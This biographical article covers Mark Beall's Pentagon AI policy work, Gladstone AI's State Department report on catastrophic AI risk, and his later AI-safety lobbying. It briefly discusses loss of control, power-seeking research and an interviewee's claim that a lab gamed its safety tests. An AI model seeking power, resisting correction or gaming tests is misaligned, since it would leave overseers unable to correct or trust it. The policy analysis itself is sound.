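# Mark Beall: Pentagon AI strategy, Gladstone AI and the AI Policy Network

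## Heading strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center

Mark Beall is an American lobbyist on artificial intelligence and a former Defense Department official. From about March 2019 he ran strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office that was meant to speed the US military's adoption of AI. He later co-founded a company, Gladstone AI, co-wrote its report to the State Department on catastrophic AI risk, and went on to lobby Congress through the AI Policy Network (AIPN), a Washington non-profit. Public biographies and press reports date his posts only loosely:

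- Before 2019: several jobs in the Pentagon's defense policy office, on the Middle East and South Asia, homeland defense, security cooperation and counterterrorism.
- Before the JAIC: special assistant to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer.
- About March 2019 until some time between September 2020 and early 2022: head of strategy and policy at the JAIC.
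- After the JAIC: Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business.
- Until 2024: co-founder and chief executive of Gladstone AI.
- 2024: a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.
- Since 2025: president of government affairs at AIPN.

The vocabulary of Beall's later posts differs from the Pentagon's in 2019, and four of the later terms recur throughout his public work.

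- *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them.
- *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.
- *Superintelligence* (ASI) is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field.
- *Loss of control* is the risk that an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and nobody can any longer correct it or shut it down.

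Definitions of AGI vary a little. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets the threshold at the level of human experts across a wide range of fields.

### The centre and its policy office

The Pentagon created the JAIC in June 2018. Gregory Allen, a colleague of Beall's, recalled in Air Force Times' *5 questions on the future of the Pentagon's top AI office* (2020) that only a handful of military projects were trying to use AI in operations at that time. The best known was Project Maven, which applied AI to drone footage. Most other military AI work was basic research with no clear path into use, and the JAIC's job was to provide that path.

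The JAIC started small. It had a 2019 budget of $90 million and was still adding staff while responsible for hundreds of AI programmes, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence* (2019). Its director was Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had run Maven, and it sat under the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases AI strategy* (2019). Beall's office was therefore one part of a centre a level below the Pentagon's top leadership. The defense authorisation act for fiscal 2021, which became law in January 2021, moved the JAIC under the deputy secretary of defense and gave it a board of advisers and the power to sign its own contracts. The JAIC ceased to exist on 1 June 2022, when a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) took over it and two other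 technology teams, Breaking Defense (2022) reported.

Two biographies from Beall's time at the center describe his office's work. According to the government-technology association ACT-IAC's *Mark Beall*, he led technical policy, strategy and communications, international and interagency affairs, and "enterprise AI talent", meaning the supply of people across the department who could build, buy or use AI. A nearly identical biography from the venture capital firm BootstrapLabs, also titled *Mark Beall*, lists industry and academic outreach instead of talent. It uses his 2019 title, so it is probably the earlier version.

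The swap likely happened because outreach had moved to Allen. He joined as chief of strategy and communications in September 2019, according to *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications* (Stevens, 2019), an announcement from the think tank he was leaving. His biography on the Government Executive site lists duties including industry and academic engagement, legislative and public affairs, and advice on the department's AI strategy. But Beall's biography kept "strategy and communications", which was Allen's exact title, and it is unclear whether Allen worked under Beall or beside him. Either way, both men could fairly say they handled strategy at the JAIC from autumn 2019.

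The only source for Beall's start date is a Breaking Defense interview from the week of 15 September 2020, which said he had started 18 months earlier, in about March 2019. The 18 months is a round number, but it can't be far out, because he spoke for the centre at a conference in June 2019. There is no firm date for his departure. Allen still had his old title in December 2020, but he was head of policy and strategy by the time of FedScoop's *JAIC piloting artificial intelligence education for DOD*, probably published in February 2022. In April 2022 CSIS (2022), the Washington think tank that had just hired Allen, called him the JAIC's former director of strategy and policy. Beall therefore held the job for at least a year and a half and at most about three years.

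### Data, industry and the ethics principles

Beall was in the post by 26 June 2019, when he spoke at a conference on AI in government in Washington. According to C4ISRNET, a trade publication on military technology, he told the audience that AI was not central to the department's organisation, so the department had to ask industry "to teach us how to use this technology and use it responsibly". He said people might ask why the Pentagon had written an AI strategy before a data strategy, and answered that "data is not sexy". He said the leadership needed something to rally the department around, and AI would serve. The less glamorous work could follow, including treating data as a strategic asset, which he called a cultural change.

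This is a candid and slightly awkward admission for an official, because it implies that the department picked its starting point partly for its appeal. Still, the diagnosis seems sound, since machine learning is of little use to an organisation that cannot find, clean and share its own records. A colleague, Major Daniel Tadross, gave the same audience an example of a project that was too ambitious for the groundwork behind it. The JAIC's predictive maintenance team, which tried to forecast when aircraft parts would fail, had begun by looking at all of military aviation maintenance. That was far too complex for AI to make any difference, and the team had to narrow the problem to one part.

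The strategy Beall was explaining predated his arrival. Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense (not the general of the same surname), approved the classified version in June 2018, and the Department of Defense issued an unclassified summary on 12 February 2019, as FedScoop (2019) reported. In the summary, the department committed to, among other things, building an AI workforce, working with companies, universities and allies, and leading in military ethics and AI safety. These commitments come close to describing the job of Beall's office, and most of what is known of his work falls under one of them.

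Beall's office was responsible for following through on the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had drafted. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the five principles on 24 February 2020 (The Washington Times, 2020). They say the military's use of AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the principles, people must "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" when they use AI systems, and there must be a way to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways (Associated Press, *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, 2020). The board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* describes 13 meetings of a working group inside the department, two practical exercises, and dozens of interviews with academics, ethicists and lawyers.

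The JAIC was responsible for putting the ethical principles into practice. Alka Patel, who led this work, had been on Beall's Strategic Engagement and Policy team since January 2020, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Alka Patel Joins JAIC as Implementation Lead for Ethical AI Principles*. Eight months after Esper's decision, the Center for a New American Security's *AI Ethical Principles* (2020) described the JAIC as still converting the principles into guidance that staff could act on, and argued that the center needed more authority and money to give them lasting effect.

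### The AI Partnership for Defense

Beall was most visible in the JAIC's diplomacy. On 15 and 16 September 2020 the centre held the first meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense, an online forum on military AI for the United States and twelve other countries. Six were NATO members (Britain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, France and Norway), three were treaty allies outside NATO (Australia, Japan and South Korea), and the others were Israel, Finland and Sweden. About 100 officials took part, including about 20 Americans. "This is historic," Beall told Breaking Defense. He said that, to his knowledge, nobody had brought this group of countries together under one banner before. The JAIC had been in touch with 40 to 50 friendly governments, and these twelve had responded most enthusiastically.

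The delegates discussed ethical principles and military uses of AI on the Tuesday, and how to implement the principles on the Wednesday. The announced topics did not include lethal autonomous weapons, the most contentious subject in military AI, and neither did the themes the Pentagon published for some later meetings. This kept the talks to subjects on which thirteen governments could agree. Beall wanted the forum to go further eventually, and said his "personal goal" was a framework for sharing and pooling data and for working together on powerful algorithms. The JAIC hoped to hold three meetings a year.

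Beall denied that the partnership was a bloc against China and Russia: "It's not about countering anybody." He did not expect either country to join soon, but said that the United States would welcome it if its competitors took up responsible AI. His later views on China are much sharper. Lena Trabucco, in *AI Partnership for Defense is a Step in the Right Direction*, an essay on an international law blog, instead saw the project as an attempt to keep an American lead over both countries by giving AI developers a reliable alternative to working with them. Beall's description fits the agenda well enough, but his superiors talked about the project in terms closer to Trabucco's. Esper had repeatedly attacked Chinese and Russian uses of AI, and when the forum met in May 2021 the centre's press office explained its value by citing "an era of great power competition".

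Trabucco supported the forum but saw three weaknesses:

- Over half of the partner countries were European, and European rules on data could get in the way of the sharing that the Americans wanted, perhaps to the point of requiring special agreements.
- Germany and the Netherlands were missing. Germany mattered most, as Europe's largest economy and a government much warier of military AI than France.
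- Beyond a list of shared values, the partnership had no clear strategy.

The JAIC dealt with the gap in membership within eight months. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined in May 2021, bringing the total to sixteen countries, according to JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense* (2021). Britain hosted the fourth meeting, on AI governance, which was the first outside the United States according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD host international AI Defence partnership forum* (2021). JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Holds fifth International Dialogue for AI in Defense* (2022) reports that Canada hosted the fifth in March 2022.

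The forum outlived the JAIC. The office that replaced the centre held the forum's eleventh meeting on 25 June 2025, still with sixteen members. The forum has met roughly twice a year, against the three times that the JAIC had hoped for. The larger hope seems to have fared worse, since the CDAO (2025) described a place to "exchange best practices", with presentations on use cases and prototypes, but mentioned no common pool of data or jointly built algorithm. If Beall's framework for sharing data exists, it has not been publicised. Trabucco's point about European law may be part of the reason, though armed forces have many other reasons to keep their data to themselves.

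Beall's share in this work is uncertain. In announcing the first meeting, the JAIC (2020) quoted Stephanie Culberson, its head of international AI policy, rather than Beall, and she was still speaking for the forum in 2022. However, Beall oversaw international affairs, and Breaking Defense reported that he had worked on cooperation with other countries since he joined. Of the achievements linked to his name at the JAIC, the forum has the best independent support.

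### The AI Education Strategy

A second product, ordered by Congress, came out the same month. The defense authorisation act for fiscal 2020 gave the Secretary of Defense 270 days to produce a strategy for teaching service members in relevant jobs about AI. The curriculum had to cover software coding, military applications, ethics, bias and the technology's weaknesses. Esper was promoting the effort by 9 September, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Pushes Ahead on Training, Global Norms for Artificial Intelligence*. The Department of Defense's *DoD AI Education Strategy* went beyond the mandate by covering all active forces, reserves and civilian employees, in every career field.

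Its starting point was that the Pentagon could not outbid technology companies for large numbers of top AI specialists and would have to train people it already had. With a workforce approaching three million, it could not train them all at once, so the planners sorted everyone into six "archetypes" according to how they would deal with AI. *Lead AI* is for generals and senior executives. *Drive AI* covers the managers who buy AI tools or oversee their development. *Create AI* covers the engineers, testers and data scientists who make the tools, and *Employ AI* covers the people who use them. *Embed AI* and *Facilitate AI* cover roles between the makers and the users.

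The planners gave training priority to senior leaders, because they could change policy and create demand from the top, and to product teams (mixed groups of managers, engineers, designers and technicians), because they would deliver the tools. They delayed training for the other groups because they thought it wasteful to train data technicians before the department had the computing platforms they would need, or to teach end users about systems that had not yet reached them. The JAIC would manage the programme centrally and teach four of the six groups, while the armed services and other parts of the department would teach the Embed and Employ groups, whose needs varied most.

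The first pilot was scheduled for October 2020. It was to teach 84 acquisition and requirements staff, who decide what the military needs and arrange to buy it, about AI and how to specify and purchase it. The department planned to run more pilots in fiscal 2021 and expand in fiscal 2022. In FedScoop's report, probably from five months into fiscal 2022, Allen was still talking about pilots, although by then they were for thousands of employees and included an introductory course with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a coding bootcamp. Allen expected hundreds of thousands to eventually get some training.

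The Thunderbird School of Global Management's *Mark Beall*, a biography written while he was running Gladstone AI and teaching at the school, credits him with "leading the design and implementation of DoD's AI Education and Strategy". No independent account confirms this. The strategy's title page names no author, and its appendix on method credits a workforce subcommittee under the JAIC's leadership and lists more than forty military and government bodies that the planners consulted. There is some circumstantial evidence for the claim, since AI talent was part of Beall's remit, the strategy came out while he was in post, and somebody at the JAIC had to be in charge of it. He may well have led the design. The claim that he led the implementation is harder to support, because most of the known training took place later, with Allen as its public face, and CSIS credits Allen with "human capital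 reforms".

The wording at Thunderbird has another oddity in its stray "and". If it is meant to claim the department's AI strategy as well, the dates rule out the design half. That strategy was finished nine months before Beall reached the JAIC, and the public summary was out about a month before. Brookings, a Washington think tank, names Brendan McCord as one of its authors and as the founder of the JAIC. Beall might have commented on a draft from one of his earlier Pentagon jobs, but nobody has reported that he did. (Allen's biography at CSIS has the same problem. It credits Allen with overseeing the strategy's "development", and Allen arrived six months after Beall.)

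### The title, and what lay outside the job

Descriptions of Beall's role at the JAIC have become grander over time. He was its "chief of strategic engagement and policy" in June 2019 and its chief of strategy and policy by about 2020. Thunderbird calls him the "first Director of the Strategy and Policy Directorate". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Mark Beall* calls him the centre's "inaugural Director of AI Strategy and Policy", and the Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr* calls him the "inaugural Pentagon AI Policy Director at the DoD Joint AI Center".

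Most of these descriptions of Beall's job are harmless. "First" is very likely right, since the JAIC was nine months old and still hiring when he arrived. A "Strategy and Policy Directorate" appears on the centre's organisation chart for September 2021, though the unit may not have had that name in his day. "Pentagon AI Policy Director" is misleading, at least when quoted without the words that follow it, because it suggests authority over AI policy for the whole department. He ran the policy office of one centre, whose influence on the armed services depended largely on persuasion and on what its superiors chose to adopt.

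Beall did not build or approve weapons either. On the same JAIC (2021) chart, the directorate handles strategy, policy, human capital and international affairs. Three other directorates handle missions, including command and control and "fires" (the military's word for attacks with weapons), software development, and budgets and purchasing, respectively. The division was similar while he was there. Photographs published by DVIDS (2020), the military's media service, show a Pentagon press briefing five days before the partnership's first meeting, with Colonel Brad Boyd as the JAIC's chief of joint warfighting operations and Jane Pinelis as its chief of testing and evaluation. The centre's largest known venture into combat systems, a warfighting contract of May 2020 worth up to $800 million, fell in Boyd's field. The JAIC could not sign such contracts itself at that time and had to go through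 other contracting offices, which, Allen complained, did not always give it top priority.

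## Co-founding Gladstone AI and writing the State Department report

After working at the JAIC and then briefly at Amazon Web Services, Beall co-founded Gladstone AI with two brothers, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who had been warning US officials that AI was about to improve very quickly. The company trained and advised the government on AI. It is best known for a report to the State Department, which came out in March 2024 as Beall was leaving.

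### A four-person company

The Harrises came from Silicon Valley. Jeremie, a former physicist, had previously founded SharpestMinds, an AI mentoring marketplace, according to Penguin Random House's *Jeremie Harris*. In GZERO's interview *Avoiding extinction*, he traced Gladstone to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. The brothers concluded that the principle behind it would keep working at larger scale and that somebody had to inform the government. They began briefing officials in 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were serious but told them the problem was another team's responsibility, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*.

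GZERO dates the company's founding to 2021, while Craft's business directory entry, *Gladstone AI*, lists 2022 and an address in Alexandria, Virginia. Beall was with the company by October 2022, because he took part in the briefings that led to the State Department's tender that month.

Gladstone sold training courses and consulting, mainly on national security. It also had AI Tracker, a platform for following advances in AI, and a web application called AI Observatory. According to the vendor profile *Gladstone AI*, the application used GPT-4 to search and summarise procurement contracts for government buyers. The company also did some technical research. Edouard Harris released its POWERplay software, which estimates how useful a position is to an AI agent, whatever the agent's goal. Researchers use such estimates to study whether AI systems would tend to seek power.

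Beall was chief executive and Edouard Harris was chief technology officer. Beall probably contributed knowledge of how Washington works and buys things, while Edouard and his brother Jeremie made the technical case. Beall's biography at the Thunderbird School describes him as a "public sector sales leader", which is consistent with that role. But the division cannot have been strict, since Jeremie also gave briefings.

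Some accounts leave Beall out of Gladstone's founding. One VentureBeat article on the State Department report says that the two brothers founded the company, and Craft lists only them as co-founders. TIME and a separate VentureBeat article, whose reporter had interviewed Beall, both call him a co-founder. He probably was one, and the other accounts may omit him only because he left early. The brothers wrote the company's next big report without him. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) discusses a possible government project to build superintelligence, covering topics such as data centre security, espionage and who should own and fund the project.

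### The commission

In late 2021 the Harrises found that the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on nuclear, chemical and biological threats, considered AI risk part of its job. After briefings from Jeremie Harris and Beall, the bureau put out a tender in October 2022 for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract, which public records date to November. ChatGPT came out at the end of that month, so the bureau had acted before most of Washington was paying attention to AI. The department did not answer when TIME asked what it had decided about monitoring AI.

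The three men produced a survey of AI technologies in 2023 and then the main report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), which they describe as thirteen months' work. They spoke with more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, staff at cloud companies and safety organisations, and people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that they also held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction challenged their analysis and draft recommendations. Gladstone delivered the report on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March.

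TIME and CNN stressed in their headlines that the government had commissioned the report, which made it sound more official than it was. Its first page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and "do not reflect the views" of the State Department or the US government. In *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, CNN's Matt Egan reported that a department official had told him the same. The White House responded by pointing to President Biden's existing executive order on AI, and nothing on record shows that the government accepted the report's argument.

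### What the authors proposed

The report concerns two dangers: loss of control and *weaponization*, which means that people use AI to design or carry out catastrophic attacks, for example with pathogens or on computer networks. Harris and colleagues argued that competition makes both worse, because the company that reaches AGI first stands to take most of the profits and so has reason to put speed ahead of safety. They set out five lines of effort:

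- **Interim safeguards**, to be imposed by the executive branch within one to three years: an observatory to track advanced AI, rules for developers, a task force to oversee them, and export controls on the supply chain.
- **Preparedness**: training for officials, warning indicators for AI incidents, and contingency plans.
- **Research**: federal money for technical safety work, and standards based on it.
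- **Law**: a new agency with the power to license advanced AI, along with civil and criminal liability.
- **International rules**: a treaty, an international agency to verify compliance, and joint supply controls with allies.

The most disputed proposal was a legal ceiling on the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. The authors based the ceiling on what they called a breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system that matched the best existing one. A regulator would choose how much warning it wanted and set limits accordingly. Their example aimed for a breakout timeline of 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions.

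The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the example's numbers in *On the Gladstone Report*. They are measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Stricter duties begin at 10²³ FLOP. From 10²⁴, a developer would need permission and would have to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. From 10²⁵, development would be banned for the time being. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵, so a model already on sale would have been above that limit. TIME described the example ceiling as just above GPT-4, which doesn't match these figures, but either way companies could not have trained anything much larger than GPT-4.

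The report also called on the government to urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison for offenders. It suggested tying chip export licences to on-chip technology that could reveal large training runs. It acknowledged that the whole approach is weakened by better algorithms, which keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. The report said a regulator could try to block the publication of efficiency research, but that this might hurt American industry and prove unworkable.

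### Beall's share

Beall is listed third on the title page, and Edouard Harris is marked as lead and corresponding author. No public source shows which parts Beall wrote. His best-documented contribution was to the briefings that preceded the tender.

The rest is inference from his background. "Lines of effort" and "indications and warnings" are standard terms in military planning and intelligence. The proposals on training officials and coordinating departments are close to what his policy office did at the JAIC, so he very likely contributed to them. But the Harrises had been talking to security officials for years by then and could have picked up the vocabulary from them.

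His public remarks don't settle the matter. He was still chief executive in January 2024, when he talked to VentureBeat about AI security circles in Washington. In a post sharing the story, he called for "common sense safeguards" before there was "an AI 9/11". He also recorded a podcast with the Center for AI Policy, *Mark Beall on AI and US National Security* (2024), about the state of AI, what it means for national security and the next steps for policymakers. By the time it came out on 18 March, he had left Gladstone for advocacy. He therefore left between January and 11 March, the day the report came out and he launched a super PAC. Jeremie Harris was chief executive by then. Although the report carries Beall's name, he spoke of it with odd distance, telling VentureBeat that Gladstone had done "a great service with its academic paper".

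### Objections and replies

Critics first attacked the interviews. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment to VentureBeat but endorsed a post on X that apparently mocked the survey as unscientific. One reply joked that a Twitter poll would be more representative. Mowshowitz, who largely shares the authors' fears, made the same complaint more carefully. He pointed out that the passage on the labs' lack of safeguards against loss of control relied on three of the about 200 people interviewed, and that a sceptic could assume these were the three most worried. He wanted to know what percentage of interviewees thought their own lab was unprepared.

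Jeremie Harris responded in GZERO that the team had sought out every important pocket of informed opinion, including sceptics of AI risk, and had talked to executives and engineers as well as safety staff. That broadens the range of views but doesn't supply the missing percentages. He also told TIME that the project had been a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their companies were on a safe course, which suggests that worried people had more reason to talk. The interviews are good evidence that there were worried people inside the labs, but they don't reliably show how common they were.

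Some of the testimony is still specific enough to matter. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* reports that staff at several labs judge their security unable to withstand a sustained theft attempt by a capable attacker. One person with direct knowledge of a lab believed that it was gaming its safety tests. The interviewees' most quoted numbers are much weaker evidence. In private, lab experts put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" in 2024 at between 4% and 20%. The authors warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened that year, but that proves little, since even the highest estimate made one unlikely.

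The report also drew a charge of alarmism. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, pointed out that Edouard Harris had once called the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that destroys the world to make paperclips, a deep and interesting question. His comment has no bearing on the report's evidence. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw "a lot of hype" but also real threats, and thought the plan was good. The report was more cautious than the headlines. It described the timing and degree of risk as highly uncertain and acknowledged that some of its recommendations might be flawed and that too much regulation could harm innovation.

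Mowshowitz's objection to the plan's compute threshold is harder to answer. He liked the plan's structure but thought a ban should start no lower than 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the example figure, and more likely at 10²⁸. Anything near 10²⁵ would have meant going backwards from models already in use. Edouard Harris replied under the post that the numbers illustrated a method and were not recommendations, because any fixed number would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said that readers would treat the examples as proposals anyway, so authors should pick ones they would actually defend. His argument is the stronger one. Developers have since trained far larger models without a catastrophe on the scale the authors feared. Harris's answer to that, which he gave to TIME, was that surviving one model and building the next was like pulling the trigger again in Russian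 roulette. The comparison has some force for each more capable model, but it is a weak reason to have stopped at GPT-4.

Open-source developers objected to the proposed ban on publishing weights. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, called the supposed extinction threat from open models "very silly" and said closed ones were more likely to cause such an event. Gregory Allen, Beall's former colleague at the JAIC, had some sympathy with the worry behind the ban but asked whether the open-source community would simply move to Europe. Edouard Harris told TIME that the team had spent a long time looking for ways around the recommendation. They kept it because users can cheaply strip the safeguards from a model once they have its weights, and because nobody can take back a published model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports both premises, describing open models as impossible to recall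 and their safeguards as easy to bypass, though it looks for a path between "open" and "closed". Allen's question about Europe remains unresolved, and the report's proposed treaty would address it only if other countries signed.

Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the State Department had wanted a neutral source of technical analysis, and that Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no ties to organisations with a stake in the result. He said that Beall's super PAC was entirely separate and that Gladstone had no say in the timing of its launch. Nothing contradicts him, but Gladstone did have a commercial interest. It sold AI training to officials and recommended that the government spend heavily on training officials. It also recommended a federal observatory to monitor AI while selling a tool for monitoring AI. Gladstone's business was publicly known, and its advice may still have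 been sound.

### What became of the proposals

Allen told TIME in 2024 that the government was extremely unlikely to outlaw training runs above a certain size without some outside shock. He was right. American rules use computing power to decide which developers have extra duties, but they don't cap it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) found in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that ambiguities in how to count computing power leave loopholes, and a ban would have had the same problem. In Gladstone's example, training above 10²⁵ FLOP would have been illegal. Anthropic's proposed framework would instead regulate models above that size from developers with large revenues, according to *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, a July 2026 essay.

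Federal policy took the opposite position on open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-source AI and cuts regulation, but also backs safety evaluations and research into how models work, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy. There is no federal licensing agency. The closest measure is a 2026 executive order that lets the government examine certain advanced models before anyone else gets access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this preview as voluntary, with a classified threshold for which models it covers.

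The milder ideas about disclosure and incident reporting have made more progress, mostly in the states. Fortune (2025) reported that California passed the first law requiring frontier companies to disclose safety information about catastrophic risks. By July 2026, both California and New York required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In Congress, Representative Nate Moran, a Texas Republican, has introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act, which Mowshowitz covered in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. These measures overlap with Gladstone's recommendations, but many other people were asking for similar things, and there is no evidence that the report led to any of them.

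## His move into lobbying, through a super PAC and the AI Policy Network

By March 2024 Beall had stopped advising the government on AI risk and started campaigning for laws to reduce it. He began with a super PAC aimed at voters. By 2025 he was lobbying members of Congress directly at the AI Policy Network (AIPN).

### Americans for AI Safety

Beall launched the super PAC, Americans for AI Safety, on 11 March 2024 with co-founder Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant who had worked on school choice and in the early Tea Party movement. Super PACs can raise and spend without limit, but they must disclose their donors and may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Beall told VentureBeat that, as far as he knew, it was the first super PAC for AI safety. He planned "a national voter education campaign on AI policy", and said the group already had its first funding and would raise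 millions of dollars in the following weeks and months.

Beall was vague about where the millions would come from. The reporter asked whether he would turn to effective altruists, who fund much of the work on AI risk, or to worried scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton. Beall said he wanted as big a coalition as possible, and that a vast majority of Americans were concerned about catastrophic risks and could decide to invest. The reporter wasn't sure, and thought many people were concerned about deepfakes and election disinformation. Even if Beall was right about public opinion, people who worry about a risk may not pay for a campaign against it.

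The reporter also found it strange that the super PAC launched on the day Gladstone published its State Department report, which looked like a non-political document. Jeremie Harris replied that the two were independent, but this addresses only Gladstone's part in the timing, not Beall's. Beall linked the two when he said "now, the real work begins" and called on Congress to pass a first AI law. He probably picked the date for the publicity. The timing made the report easier to dismiss as advocacy, though picking a date for publicity isn't improper.

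It is unclear how much of the money arrived. Later biographies of Beall from AIPN, AIPI and the Federation of American Scientists omit the super PAC, which would be odd if it had run a national campaign. Steinhauser went on to found and lead the Alliance for Secure AI. According to the encyclopedia entry *Alliance for Secure AI*, the group has opposed a moratorium on state AI laws and runs a website that tracks job losses attributed to AI.

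Beall was early. Two years later, AI had become a major cause in campaign finance, led by other people. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours lighter regulation, had raised more than $140 million with its affiliates. On the other side, Public First Action, which wants stronger oversight, had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

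### Two organisations with one leadership

Daniel Colson, who had earlier co-founded the financial technology company Reserve, founded and runs both AIPN and its sister organisation, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI). They differ mainly in their tax status. AIPI is a 501(c)(3) charity, so donations to it are tax-deductible, but it can do only limited lobbying and must stay out of elections. AIPN is a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation, which can lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose and do some election work, but donations to it are not tax-deductible.

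Neither has to disclose its donors publicly. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues that this secrecy matters less when a 501(c)(4) holds educational events or runs polls than when it gives money to super PACs. AIPN's known work is mostly events and lobbying.

In practice, the law separates the two organisations' work more than their staff. Explaining superintelligence to a congresswoman over dinner is education, and either organisation could pay for it. Asking her to vote for a bill is lobbying, which is better left to AIPN. Colson, Beall and several colleagues hold posts at both. One of those colleagues, the prominent forecaster Peter Wildeford, is head of policy at AIPI and, according to MATS's *Peter Wildeford*, at AIPN too. Such overlap is common in Washington, but it makes it hard to tell which organisation achieved what.

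Beall's main title at AIPN is president of government affairs, and he directs its dealings with Congress and the executive branch. Some biographies call him its president, including the one attached to *Ahead of Beijing*, an article by Kelly and Beall that grew out of Beall's work in Shanghai and Beijing in 2026. He is also president of AIPI, in charge of strategy and external affairs. No source gives a start date. AIPN had a registered lobbying firm from 15 April 2025, and Beall was very likely in post by that June, when he testified to a House committee.

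AIPI has also slightly exaggerated his record. In its appeal for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund, it calls him a former "Director for AI Policy at the Pentagon", without mentioning the JAIC, and says he advised seven secretaries of defense. He may have worked on papers that reached seven secretaries, since he held several Pentagon jobs, but AIPI doesn't explain the number in the appeal.

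### Dinners, briefings and hired lobbyists

In a 2025 funding appeal, *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, AIPN's chief operating officer, Jeffrey Starr, wrote that the group had held more than two dozen private events over the previous year to lobby important members of Congress. The events lasted one to three hours and were usually dinners, with about half for each party. Starr thought AIPN stood out because it talked to politicians openly about AGI and loss of control, while most groups lobbied on present-day harms, and because senior people in both parties were willing to listen.

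A long dinner has an advantage over an office meeting for this subject because the argument about superintelligence has many steps, most members are new to it, and a politician can ask naive or alarmed questions in private without seeing them in the news. But outsiders can't check what was said or whether it changed anyone's mind.

Starr's one example from Beall's work was a recent briefing to the House Democratic Caucus on superintelligence and its extreme risks. Ted Lieu, the caucus's vice chair, had shared Beall's post about it, which is good evidence that the briefing took place and that Lieu didn't mind being associated with it. But Lieu has a computer science degree and had worked on AI policy for years, so he was already interested in the subject.

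Beall doesn't always lead with loss of control. An article on Rep. Min's website describes another gathering of lawmakers, where the Arizona Republican Eli Crane asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". It reports that Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security concerns. The reporter may have left out the rest of what he said, but this is a natural argument for a former Pentagon official to make to people who care about defence.

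AIPN also hires outside firms. Starr listed the Vogel Group, which advises on strategy, introduces AIPN to politicians and helps manage its lobbying. Skyline Capitol registered to lobby for AIPN in April 2025. In its *Lobbying Registration* (2025), Skyline said it would lobby on the promise and dangers of transformative AI, including "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". Its lead lobbyist was Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican who sat in the House from 2013 to 2023, and its other two lobbyists had worked for him.

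AIPN's federal filings show the same effort to reach both parties. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for January to March lists six lobbyists: Stewart's team of three, a former aide to a Texas Republican, and two people who had worked for Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi and Richard Blumenthal. The *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June adds a second former congressman, Anderson Ferguson, who left the House in 2025.

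Beall is on neither list, even though he directs the work. Under federal law, a person counts as a lobbyist for a client only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. Testimony to a committee doesn't count as a contact. Beall may not meet both conditions, or AIPN may class his dinners and briefings as education. Both reports list only the House and Senate as places where AIPN lobbied, so they don't show any work he may have done with the executive branch in those months.

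### The money

AIPN is a small lobby that needed $1.17 million for its 501(c)(4) work in 2025. When Starr appealed for funds, it had received $629,000 and pledges of another $125,000, all from individuals, which left a gap of about $412,000. One donor then gave the full $100,000 AIPN sought on Manifund. Starr expected to spend about 65% of donations on core staff and about 20% on outside lobbying firms.

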